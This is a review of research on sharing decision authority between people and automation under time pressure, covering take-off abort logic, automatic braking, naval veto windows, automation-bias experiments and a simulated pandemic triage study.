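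Inagaki similarly finds that the pilot should have authority far below V1, but that the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate because she can't tell whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation. He concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

This is a proof about the model, so it holds only as far as the model's assumptions do. In the invented example, the pilot would do better than the computer even close to V1 if she hesitated in fewer than about one alert in 220. Setting a real boundary would require measuring how often trained pilots hesitate, which is hard because the event is so rare and dangerous. The result also doesn't support improvising, because the pilot and the computer exchange authority at speeds that engineers could set before the flight.

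Inagaki also considered how to help a pilot who keeps authority throughout. A conventional display shows "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies while the aircraft accelerates. Inagaki concluded that such warnings do not effectively reduce accidents from aborted take-offs. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999), a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than an "Engine failure" caution.

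Such advice is "time-fragile", meaning it can quickly become wrong. A pilot who reads "Abort" just before V1 and acts just after it is following advice that is no longer correct. Inagaki and colleagues argued that this might affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and they designed a display to make the fragility visible. Inagaki reports that in the 1999 experiments, decisions were less accurate with better displays than when authority passed between human and computer. A clear instruction saves the time needed to interpret an alert, but the pilot still has to read it and act.

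### Warning a person or acting for them

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses equations to compare advice with automatic action when a car's driver fails to brake. Let *s* be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, *n* the probability that it detects that the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning. A warning prevents the accident with probability *s* × *n* × *r*, and automatic braking with probability *s* × *n*, which is at least as high. With illustrative values of 0.95 for *s*, 0.98 for *n* and 0.70 for *r*, a warning prevents 65 percent of accidents and automatic braking 93 percent.

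False alarms weaken the case for automatic action. The computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one equally often whether it warns the driver or brakes for her, but a false warning only irritates her, while false braking may cause the car behind to hit hers. Safe situations are also far more common. Suppose there are 10,000 safe situations for every dangerous one, and the computer misjudges one safe situation in 10,000. For every 100 dangerous situations, automatic braking then prevents about 28 more accidents than a warning would, but it also brakes unnecessarily about 98 times. That may be a good trade-off on a road, where most sudden braking does no damage, but it would be a terrible one on a ship if each false alarm launched an interceptor at an airliner.

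If the computer waited for more evidence before intervening, it would raise fewer false alarms, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later warning also leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic action doesn't need that time, so it loses less from waiting. Waiting would also shorten the ship's veto window.

### How to write a protocol down

Designers have several methods for recording who does what, including team design patterns. The pattern that van Tuijn and colleagues wrote for a crew and its uncrewed boats has a title, a short description and a structure that divides each decision stage between human and machine. It also lists the capabilities each side needs. The operator must be able to interpret raw sensor data, judge ranked options under time pressure and know which tasks the machine performs. The software must attach confidence values to its interpretations and give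 reasons for its proposals. The pattern ends with its claimed advantages and known disadvantages, so a navy that reuses it can see the risks.

Van Tuijn and colleagues add an interaction design pattern, which describes how operator and machine interact in a concrete situation. It states a problem, a solution, when to use the solution and the reasoning behind it. For the ship, the team pattern would record that an officer may veto launches, while the interaction pattern would record that a 15-second countdown appears on her left screen and that a single button stops it.

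Crews use plays during the event. According to Neerincx and colleagues, Miller and colleagues introduced them in 2005, modelling them on sports playbooks. If the officer calls "shield north", for example, the radar could concentrate on the northern sector, the software could rank the contacts there, and the gun crew could cover the south. The two words replace a series of orders, provided that everyone has rehearsed the same meaning. A protocol also has to specify who picks the play, or the crew could disagree about whether the software may start one. Van Tuijn and colleagues' framework includes a level of automation called "play delegation", at which the human sets goals and limits, the machine picks a suitable play, and the human has a limited time to veto it.

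Work agreements set the terms on which people and machines cooperate. Neerincx and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal by Mioch and colleagues for agreements that a team can adapt as circumstances change, covering how much autonomy the machine has and what it reports to whom. An agreement on the ship might say that while the officer is dealing with one missile, the software interrupts her only for contacts within ten kilometres. This controls how often the software interrupts her, which neither the veto rule nor the play does. Researchers have tried out team design patterns in simulated triage and plays in simulated military command, but documenting a protocol clearly doesn't show that people will follow it or that its roles are well chosen.

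### Situations that nobody foresaw

A written protocol covers the situations its writers imagined. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that operators needed to monitor and cool the reactors. The procedures they had prepared no longer applied, so even operators who knew their roles could have been unsure what to do. They had to reason from what they knew of the plant.

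The threshold for negotiation can take account of this. Suppose the 10 percent error rate with fixed roles combines a 5 percent rate in situations the designers foresaw with an 80 percent rate in those they did not, and that one situation in 15 is unforeseen. If an enemy changes tactics and two in 15 become unforeseen, the overall error rate rises to 15 percent and the threshold rises from 6.25 to about 11.5 percent. This assumes that negotiation works as well as before, which is optimistic, since the new tactics may surprise the team just as much as the designers. Planners cannot count unforeseen situations in advance, so they can only look at how often past exercises and operations went outside the written procedures.

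Ordinary changes during an event can also make a fixed division of roles unsuitable. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner's two navigation functions, lateral and vertical. If each had to stay with either the pilots or the machine for the whole flight, only four designs would be possible. None would be practical, because pilots usually handle both functions during take-off and often hand both to the automation in cruise. He also describes a crew that has prepared an automatic landing when a strong wind forces a change of runway. The new runway lies beyond mountains and has no equipment for automatic landing, so the pilots must fly the approach by hand, under time pressure and with a higher workload.

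Designers have long tried to divide work between people and machines by comparing their abilities. In a well-known list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951, people are better at judgement and improvisation, and machines at speed and routine work. Inagaki objects that whichever is better on average may not be better at every moment. People get tired, and with only two seconds to act, they may fail at a task that they do better than a machine in calm conditions.

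A fixed division of roles can also leave some tasks unassigned. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when its ground-proximity system warned the pilots. They immediately began to climb but did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. The system was designed to warn and the pilots were expected to manoeuvre, but no part of the system was responsible for detecting the contradiction between full thrust and an extended speed brake. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the brake could have prevented the crash. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the engineer Amy Pritchett argues more generally that designers should explicitly coordinate human and machine roles instead of just dividing up functions.

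The Cali case is evidence against an incomplete protocol more than against fixed roles, because an automatic brake retraction would itself be a rule set in advance. This reply works less well for the wind and tsunami cases, because adding a rule for every past surprise doesn't prepare a crew for the next one, and a longer protocol is harder to remember.

### Responsibility without time

At seven kilometres in the earlier example, the officer had just over one second to authorise a launch, which was too little time to assess the contact. If the protocol fixes her role as the person who decides, investigators will blame her for a decision she had no real control over.

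Jalaeian and colleagues warn that overloaded people "will be held responsible for automated actions they cannot possibly control". They ask designers to give people both the power to take over and the time to monitor and intervene. Their example of automation that did not defer to people is the Boeing 737 Max, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control. Two crashes killed 346 people. Inagaki and Sheridan take a similar view of blame, but they argue that a machine should sometimes take over without permission, partly because it may be unwise to hold a person responsible for an accident that left her almost no time to act. According to Aerospace America, Pritchett also sees a gap between authority and responsibility in aviation regulations.

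Jalaeian and colleagues' remedy may not be available to the officer. Designers can give her an override button, but they can't give her more than a second to use it unless the radar detects the missile earlier. If they accept that she can't make the decision, they have to say who does. A defender of fixed roles can reply that a written protocol makes this easier to establish, because it records who chose the length of the countdown, who approved the default and who switched on the automatic mode. This is a good reply if investigators follow the record back to those people, but the protocol makes it easier to blame the officer if they stop at her.

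Neerincx and colleagues state that meaningful control depends on who decides, when they decide and how long they have to think. Planners should therefore assign a decision to a person only after testing whether people like her can make it in the time available. If they can't, planners should state openly in the protocol that the machine decides and that the commander is responsible for having enabled it.

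### Agreeing beforehand how roles will change

Most of these objections apply to roles that never change, so one response is to decide beforehand when roles will change. Neerincx and colleagues include both prepared routines and adaptive task allocation in their six planning guidelines, and they expect static allocation to work less well when conditions change quickly. Routines and adaptation seem to conflict, since people rehearse a routine so that it will stay the same. Neerincx and colleagues combine them by asking planners to specify in advance how the machine's autonomy should vary with urgency, workload and the need for human involvement.

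Their six guidelines come from a literature review and two workshops, one with 21 international experts. They did not test whether teams that follow all six do better than teams that don't, although they cite an earlier study that found efficiency gains from adaptive allocation in military command. Experts often agree on untested advice, so the guidelines are best treated as a reasonable list of things to plan for.

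Inagaki describes several kinds of trigger for a handover rule. A critical event, such as the detection of an incoming missile, is the easiest to build because it requires no information about the operator's state, but the rule therefore treats a fresh operator and an exhausted one alike. A measurement-based trigger uses signs of workload, such as heart rate or falling performance. This can suit the individual operator, but sensors react to irrelevant fluctuations, people may dislike constant monitoring, and performance falls only after help was needed. Designers can also predict overload with a model of the operator, if the model is good enough.

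Planners must also decide whether the machine may act on the trigger by itself. One automatic system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot responds firmly, it does nothing more, but if he doesn't respond, it takes control and pulls up. Engineers defined this handover long before the flight. It is easy to justify as a default because an unconscious pilot can't approve anything, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. The choice is harder for the Aegis naval combat system. In one of its modes, weapon delivery is automatic but an operator presses the fire button. Another mode is fully automated, for attacks that leave too little time for an operator to do this.

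The experiments that Inagaki reviews do not establish whether people or automatic triggers are generally better at deciding when automation should take over. Participants performed several tasks at once, such as tracking a target and managing resources. In one experiment, they managed resources more efficiently when they could decide for themselves whether to switch on the automation. Another found that leaving the decision to people may bring less benefit when workload changes abruptly, and in a third, tired participants were less likely to use automation when they should have. Combat and resuscitation involve both sudden changes and fatigue, which favours automatic triggers, but a wrong handover in the laboratory endangered no one.

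In a computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear power plant, the expected time to complete the procedure was shortest when the machine acted unless an operator vetoed it, but the operators' mental workload was lowest when the machine acted first and then reported. The best rule may therefore depend on whether a team most needs to save time or to reduce mental workload.

Changing roles can also create problems. If a trigger is too sensitive, authority may pass back and forth. In one experiment, researchers alternated a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. The ship's protocol reduces this risk because it hands authority over when more than four missiles are inbound and returns it after a minute of clear sky. People may also misjudge whether the conditions of a complicated rule hold. Inagaki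 describes an operator who believes one condition has occurred when the software has detected a slightly different one, so the machine surprises her even though it follows its rule exactly.

People may also come to depend on the machine to alert them when they need to take over. In an experiment that Inagaki describes, 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently. When the car ahead braked hard, an alert signalled that they had to brake themselves. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system gave none in the eighth, and the students responded significantly later. A handover rule that depends on an alert therefore needs a fallback in case the alert doesn't come, and the crew has to practise the fallback.

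### What people still have to judge

Even with a well-designed handover rule, someone must still judge whether its conditions have really been met. On the ship, the count of inbound missiles comes from the software's own labels. If four missiles approach and the software wrongly labels an airliner as a fifth, that error triggers the handover and takes authority from the officer who might have corrected it. The planners could require her to confirm the count, but this would use some of the time the handover was supposed to save.

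People must also judge whether the rule was meant for the situation they face. A rule that passes authority to the machine during a mass attack assumes that most contacts are hostile. An attack that begins near a busy air route may trigger the rule even though that assumption is false. Two prepared plays may both fit, or an order from headquarters may conflict with both. Planners can decide in advance who may suspend the protocol and which simpler arrangement replaces it, but not whether a particular situation calls for suspending it.

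Returning authority to a person also requires judging whether that person is ready for it. Inagaki describes a car whose computer detects that the driver has stopped steering actively. The computer could hand the steering back to make him more alert, but he may have stopped because he is drowsy. Likewise, the ship's software can detect from a minute of clear sky that the attack has paused, but not whether the officer is ready to take over again, so somebody has to check.

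## Laboratory experiments on machine advice under time pressure

In a fast event, people have little time to check a machine's output. Laboratory experiments test how well they check it under deadlines set by researchers. In a typical experiment, participants make dozens of small judgements, such as whether an X-rayed bag contains a forbidden object, while a computer program offers its own answer. The researchers know when the program is wrong, and they often measure automation bias as overreliance, the share of faulty recommendations that participants accept.

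### Whether haste makes people follow the machine

Early work suggested that a deadline could help. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that Rice and Keller found in 2009 that operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and so did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice more often and did as well as the aid or better. Someone who accepts every recommendation is as accurate as the aid. An operator who is right 80 percent of the time on her own would therefore gain 15 percentage points by always following an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, but lose 20 by always following one that is right 60 percent of the time. The later paper, as its title indicates, considers the benefit of time pressure limited.

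Researchers now often treat it as settled that time pressure makes people rely more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much programmers depend on AI tools, and tests it by giving 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 four hours. The measure passes if the one-hour group scores higher. Because this test assumes that a shorter deadline increases reliance, its result can't be evidence for that assumption. Some of the studies the paper cites in support found more mixed results.

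*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports an experiment in which 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered alone, saw a program's opinion, and could then change their answer. The program was wrong about half of the reviews. In the timed condition, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

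Time pressure slightly lowered accuracy. When the program's advice came with an explanation, participants under time pressure became worse at both adopting correct advice and resisting incorrect advice. Greater reliance on the program would not explain both changes, since it would have led participants to accept more correct advice. Both changes are tentative findings, because in the statistical models time pressure predicted accuracy but neither of these measures.

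Participants also hurried more than they had to. They took about 30 seconds per review without the time limit but only about 20 seconds with it, leaving a third of the permitted time unused. If naval officers react similarly, they may spend much less than 15 seconds thinking during a 15-second veto countdown.

In van Rossum's master's thesis *Under Pressure* (2025), 74 participants judged images that resembled QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. With enough time, they tended to go against the less accurate AI advice. Time pressure reduced this tendency but did not make them follow the more accurate AI advice more often. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

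### Advice before or after a first judgement

A protocol can specify when the machine's advice appears as well as who decides. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had participants play doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. Some participants saw a program's recommendation together with each case. Others answered alone first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The program recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

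Participants under time pressure saw a clock count down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, and those who got the advice later were given another 20 seconds to reconsider. The limit was only a recommendation, so participants could keep working after the clock reached zero.

The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. When advice came first, participants accepted 51 percent of faulty recommendations without time pressure and 56 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after the researchers removed it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In a second experiment, each of 316 participants therefore worked either always or never under time pressure.

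| Arrangement | Accuracy score, untimed → timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed → timed | Faulty advice accepted, untimed → timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | Does not apply |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Under time pressure, participants who saw the advice first and those who saw it later had similar scores, with an inferior medicine counted as half right. Those who saw it first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but accepted more faulty advice (p = 0.04). In 20 minutes they could solve about 29 puzzles, compared with 22 for the others. Showing the advice first therefore suits a long queue of cases. An officer who has one decision to make, and enough time to see the advice first or later, gains little from the saved seconds and is still more likely to accept a wrong label if she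 sees the advice first.

The similar scores also depend on how often the program was right. Quickly accepting good advice made up for the bad advice, but it would make up for less if the program failed more often or if an enemy had learned to deceive the program.

The evidence that time pressure increased overreliance is clearer when advice came first than when it came later. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of 7 to 29 points for the increase when advice came first. For later advice, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 20. Because the intervals overlap so much, the experiment can't establish that time pressure had a larger effect in one order than the other.

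Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into those who accepted more faulty advice and those who accepted less, and found that behaviour in the first half of the session predicted behaviour in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the first group scored 55 percent with early advice and 70 percent with late advice. The second group did about equally well with both and was faster with early advice. In principle, a navy could use exercises to choose early or late advice for each officer, although these findings come from an exploratory analysis of part of the sample.

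Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found a clearer advantage for late advice. Participants inspected X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance only among participants without the aid. Viewing time was fixed, so early advice could not save time as it did in the alien task. But the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison is weaker than if participants had been randomly assigned to one order or the other. In both experiments, participants working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

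Late advice also has a drawback, because people who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to a correction. Swaroop and colleagues mention this explanation in connection with Fogliato and colleagues (2022), *Who Goes First?*, a study of X-ray diagnosis. In that study, whether advice came early or late did not affect how long people took, so the speed advantage of early advice may also depend on the task and on whether people are in a hurry.

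### Anchoring on whatever comes first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one encounters. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, and people tend to stop once they reach something plausible. They adjust less when they have less time.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) gave 47 online workers 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case to predict whether a student would pass a course. Each case showed ten facts about the student and a program's prediction. The researchers told participants that the program was 85 percent accurate, but reversed eight of its correct predictions in the test. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per second, with a 95 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, which amounts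 to 1.5 to 27 points over the 15 extra seconds.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite: participants were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. They had answered spatial reasoning or counting problems alone before seeing the suggestion.

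Anchoring can explain both results. Extra time let people move away from the answer they began with. In the student task this was the machine's answer, while in Cao's tasks it was their own, so they moved towards the machine's. Anchoring would also explain why, in the alien task, time pressure increased overreliance when the recommendation came first.

van Rossum found some direct support for this idea by fitting an evidence-accumulation model to participants' answers. Advice mainly shifted the starting point, as if people already had some evidence for the recommended answer before they looked. The effect can be calculated for the officer who receives clues that are each right 70 percent of the time. Suppose she treats the machine's label as one extra clue.

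| When she decides | Right without a label | Right after a correct label | Right after a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| When one answer leads by three clues | 93% | 97% | 82% |
| When one answer leads by two clues | 84% | 95% | 59% |

She loses 11 points from a wrong label if she can wait for a lead of three, and 25 points if she has to settle for a lead of two. A correct label also helps her more when she is rushed, so whether the labels help her overall again depends on how often the machine is right.

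However, a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people in five groups, suggests that more time alone may not be enough to undo an anchor. One group had 25 seconds when the program's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When the program's confidence was low and its advice was wrong, this group was right in 37.5 percent of cases, compared with 36.4 percent for a group that always had 17.5 seconds. People who had 25 seconds and no help from the program were right in about 62 percent of the same cases. Accuracy was 43.8 percent in a group that had the 25- and 10-second limits and also saw whether the program's confidence was low or high.

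Part of the gap between 62 and 37.5 percent is unavoidable, because anyone who gives advice some weight will do worse when it is wrong. Across all cases, the groups with advice were right 61 to 62 percent of the time, the same as people alone. The extra seconds did little until participants knew why they might need them. A ship's display could similarly flag an uncertain label instead of just giving the officer more time to look at it.

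The original findings may also have simpler explanations. After 10 seconds, some participants may not have finished reading about the student, in which case accepting the program's answer was sensible. Cao and colleagues may have left some people too little time to consider the suggestion. If people anchor on their own first answer, a shorter first look should presumably give them a weaker anchor and make them more willing to follow the machine, but the effect of the first look varied with the task. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying both the order of advice and the time for each step in one experiment.

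Under a short deadline, people risk keeping whichever answer came first. If a protocol has the officer label the contact before she sees the machine's label, it also needs to give her enough time for a second look, or she may keep her own mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) investigates a related problem among pathology experts, in which inaccurate AI output confirms an opinion that was already wrong. Forming an opinion first doesn't protect against this problem, because the two answers agree.

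### How often experts err and how badly

Most of these participants were online workers. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathology staff, including pathologists and trainees. They estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a judgement that laboratories need before some genetic tests. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with a real AI model's estimate beside each one. For half of the images in each round, a clock counted down from ten seconds.

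The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold but then followed the model to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (about 7 percent), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

Time pressure had no visible effect on how often experts adopted wrong advice, but their errors appeared larger. In the cases of automation bias, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 points with it. An estimate just over the threshold and one far over it count equally in the frequency of errors, but the sizes of those errors are very different.

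Both results are imprecise. A rough calculation, which treats the estimates as independent although they were not quite, is compatible with time pressure raising or lowering the frequency by about 4 percentage points, and with it making the errors anywhere from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger. Rosbach and colleagues reported only descriptive figures for these cases because there were so few. The evidence is firmer across all images, where the experts moved significantly closer to the model's estimates under time pressure (p < 0.01).

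The 7 percent figure also can't be compared directly with the 59 percent in the alien task, because Rosbach's team divided by all estimates made with AI, including those where the model was right, while Swaroop's team divided only by faulty recommendations. In Rosbach's study, the rate among wrong recommendations must have been higher than 7 percent.

AI support lowered the experts' average error, but it did not clearly help at the threshold that matters for the genetic test. At that threshold, following the model led them to a correct answer 29 times and a wrong one 38 times. A protocol can therefore improve average accuracy but worsen the yes-or-no decision people have to make.

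### Aids that inform and aids that choose

An aid that displays data leaves more work to the person than one that recommends an action, but it makes mistakes easier to find. *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) is the classic test in a military setting. Eighteen participants paired enemy targets with friendly weapons. One aid listed the relevant data, while three others ranked or recommended pairings. The aids were right 60 or 80 percent of the time.

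Reliable automation made decisions faster. When the more reliable aids failed, people lost more accuracy with those that ranked or recommended pairings than with the one that listed data. When the 60 percent reliable aids failed, performance suffered with both types. The type of aid therefore mattered more when people had more reason to trust the aid. The experiment did not vary the deadline, so it can't establish whether time pressure increases this difference.

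The result adds a caveat to the case for the "Go" or "Abort" display in the take-off experiments. If such a display shows the wrong action, the pilot has to notice the error and then work out the right action herself in the time that remains.

In a more recent experiment, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*). Participants detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds, according to a summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

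Refusing a machine's advice may take longer than accepting it. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf put some participants through a standard procedure that induces social stress. Participants then learned patterns with advice from one reliable and one unreliable AI partner. Decisions against the advice took longer, especially when it came from the reliable partner. Motivated participants under high stress took the longest.

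Planners should set the length of a veto window by the time people need to refuse, measured under stress. Suppose an officer needs six seconds to agree with a launch and ten seconds to reject one. An eight-second window gives her time to agree but cuts off most of her rejections, so launches she was about to stop will go ahead.

People can also use an aid more while still thinking for themselves. In 2009, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people who matched missiles to missions to plan strikes and could use automation for help. When the researchers changed the time requirements towards the end of the task, participants used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. How often people use a machine is therefore a poor measure of whether they have stopped checking it.

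### Simulated drone attacks

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers from Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each played a drone pilot deciding whether to attack a group of enemies, with a limit of 15 seconds in some blocks and 4 seconds in others. In half the conditions, an AI recommendation appeared after the participant had reviewed the scenario and before the final choice. If time ran out, the next scenario began.

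Participants attacked 96 percent of the time when an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of the time when it was clearly wrong, and 60 percent of the time in difficult scenarios. In the difficult scenarios, an attack offered a military advantage but carried a high risk to civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops. The type of scenario was the only factor with a reported effect on the attack rate. The researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but they reported no such change.

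An unchanged overall attack rate doesn't establish that participants ignored the AI. If the AI advised attacking in some scenarios and holding fire in others, participants could follow its advice more often under pressure without attacking more often overall. Measuring reliance would require comparing each decision with the advice that preceded it.

After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI and 69 with it (p = 0.002). It was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4 seconds (p = 0.01), and in the difficult scenarios it fell from 74 to 70. These changes are small, and participants still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But someone can also feel less responsible because four seconds is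 very little time, with or without a machine.

Researchers disagree about what the luggage experiments imply about time pressure. Salatino and colleagues cite them as evidence that time pressure causes harm, and note that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as an example of people relying less on an aid when time is short. Both descriptions could be right, because people can use an aid less overall and still accept much of its bad advice.

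### From the laboratory to a crew

Experiments can establish causes because participants are randomly assigned a deadline or an order of advice. In the second alien experiment, for example, the people under time pressure were not more careless or less experienced to begin with, so the pressure is the best explanation for the extra faulty advice they accepted. Researchers can rarely make such a clean comparison using records of real operations.

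Participants in these experiments had very little training. Those in the alien task solved three practice puzzles correctly before they began, and those who judged hotel reviews practised on two. A single five-minute timed block changed how people worked afterwards, which suggests that months of drill could have a much larger effect. Drill might teach a crew to notice faulty labels, but it might also teach them to accept labels quickly, particularly if the software in their exercises is nearly always right.

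Real stakes could make people either more or less likely to follow bad advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but still tended to defer more to incorrect AI advice. Haduong and Smith also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer, and some groups became worse at resisting bad advice. Losing 80 cents is far less serious than losing a ship or a patient, so neither result settles how a frightened officer would behave.

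The studies from 2025 and 2026 extend the evidence to military participants and clinicians. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), for example, studied emergency care providers making paediatric trauma decisions. These studies have not overturned the older finding that people follow bad advice too often, but they make it harder to claim that a shorter deadline always makes this worse or that experts are immune.

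Nearly all of these experiments test one person at a time, who can't ask a colleague, hand the decision to someone else or use a rehearsed procedure. Researchers have repeatedly varied only one part of a protocol, which is whether people see the machine's advice before or after making their own judgment. They have seldom varied what happens if nobody answers. A closer test of the ship's protocol would train some crews for weeks to label contacts before seeing the machine's label, and others to label them afterwards. It would also vary whether the system launches if nobody answers, and introduce a wrong label only after the crews had come to trust the system.

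## Simulations of triage, trauma care and rescue

A few studies have put health workers and rescuers in scenarios that resemble their work and varied who makes the decisions. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, had seven health professionals in the Netherlands triage patients in an imagined pandemic, first alone and then with software in three roles. The paper's introduction calls the participants experienced ambulance nurses, but its methods section lists four people who had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three hospital professionals.

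### Four ways to share triage

Each round had 16 patients, and participants sent each one to intensive care, a general ward or home. There were too few beds for everyone who needed one. Patients received no care and got worse while they waited, so a slow decision could do as much harm as a wrong one.

| Round | What the software does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
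| Alone | Nothing | Decides on every patient | The patient waits and gets worse |
| Advice | Recommends care and shows the chance of survival with each option | Decides on every patient | The patient waits and gets worse |
| Dynamic task allocation | Divides the patients, keeps the routine ones and leaves moral dilemmas to the person | Decides on the dilemmas and may move any patient from one list to the other | The software treats the patients on its own list; the others wait |
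| Supervised autonomy | Decides on every patient after a fixed delay | Watches and may ask for reasons | The software acts |

Participants could not veto a decision during the delay in the last round. They could only watch what the software did and adjust its instructions before a later session. Van der Waa and colleagues intended this arrangement for work that is too fast for people, such as missile defence, or for settings where communication is unreliable.

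### Priorities set before the patients arrive

In the last two rounds, the software used priorities that each participant had set beforehand in a questionnaire. The questionnaire covered the patient's age, profession and gender, and whether the patient had children. For each characteristic, participants could favour a group, such as patients under 60, or set no priority.

The software then gave each patient a score. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild symptoms for 1. Each priority added 0.25 if the patient met it and subtracted 0.25 if not. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

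Suppose a doctor favours patients under 60 and patients with children, and sets no other priority. A 40-year-old mother with average symptoms starts with 2 points, which would put her on the ward. The two priorities raise her score to 2.5 and qualify her for intensive care. A childless 70-year-old with severe symptoms starts with 3 points and drops to 2.5, so he also qualifies, and the two are tied. If only one intensive care bed is left, the software passes both patients to the doctor under dynamic task allocation, but gives the bed to whichever patient came first under supervised autonomy.

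A third priority, such as one for medical staff, can change the outcome more than the doctor might expect.

| Symptoms | Meets both of two priorities | Meets neither of two | Meets all of three priorities | Meets none of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.5, intensive care | 2.5, intensive care | 3.75, intensive care | 2.25, ward |
| Average | 2.5, intensive care | 1.5, ward | 2.75, intensive care | 1.25, home |
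| Mild | 1.5, ward | 0.5, home | 1.75, ward | 0.25, home |

With three priorities, a young nurse with children and average symptoms goes to intensive care, while a severely ill patient who meets none of the priorities goes to the ward. The doctor may never have intended this. The questionnaire covered which groups she preferred, but not how much illness a preference should outweigh or whether one preference mattered more than another. Planners could find such cases by showing the doctor pairs of patients before the event and asking whether she accepts the result.

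The software was supposed to leave moral dilemmas to the doctor, but under the published rule it did so only when two patients had the same score and one bed was available. It would have sent the severely ill patient with 2.25 points to the ward as a routine case, although her age, job and family had determined the outcome. The doctor could have moved this patient to the doctor's own list, but only after noticing her among the others.

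### Feeling in control

None of the participants in this simulation felt that they controlled the software through the questionnaire, even though some noticed that its decisions matched their answers. Some researchers argue, by contrast, that people who set a machine's criteria in advance have already influenced its decisions. One participant trusted the software because its reasoning was clear, but did not always agree with it.

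Five of the seven participants ranked the advice arrangement first, mainly because they felt they had complete control. Six liked supervised autonomy least, and the seventh would have accepted it only with the power to overrule the software. Participants felt less responsible for the patients as the software took over more. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that they felt responsible was 4.58 with advice and 4.16 with dynamic task allocation, which only six people tried because of a technical fault. They felt least responsible under supervised autonomy, and several had little motivation to supervise.

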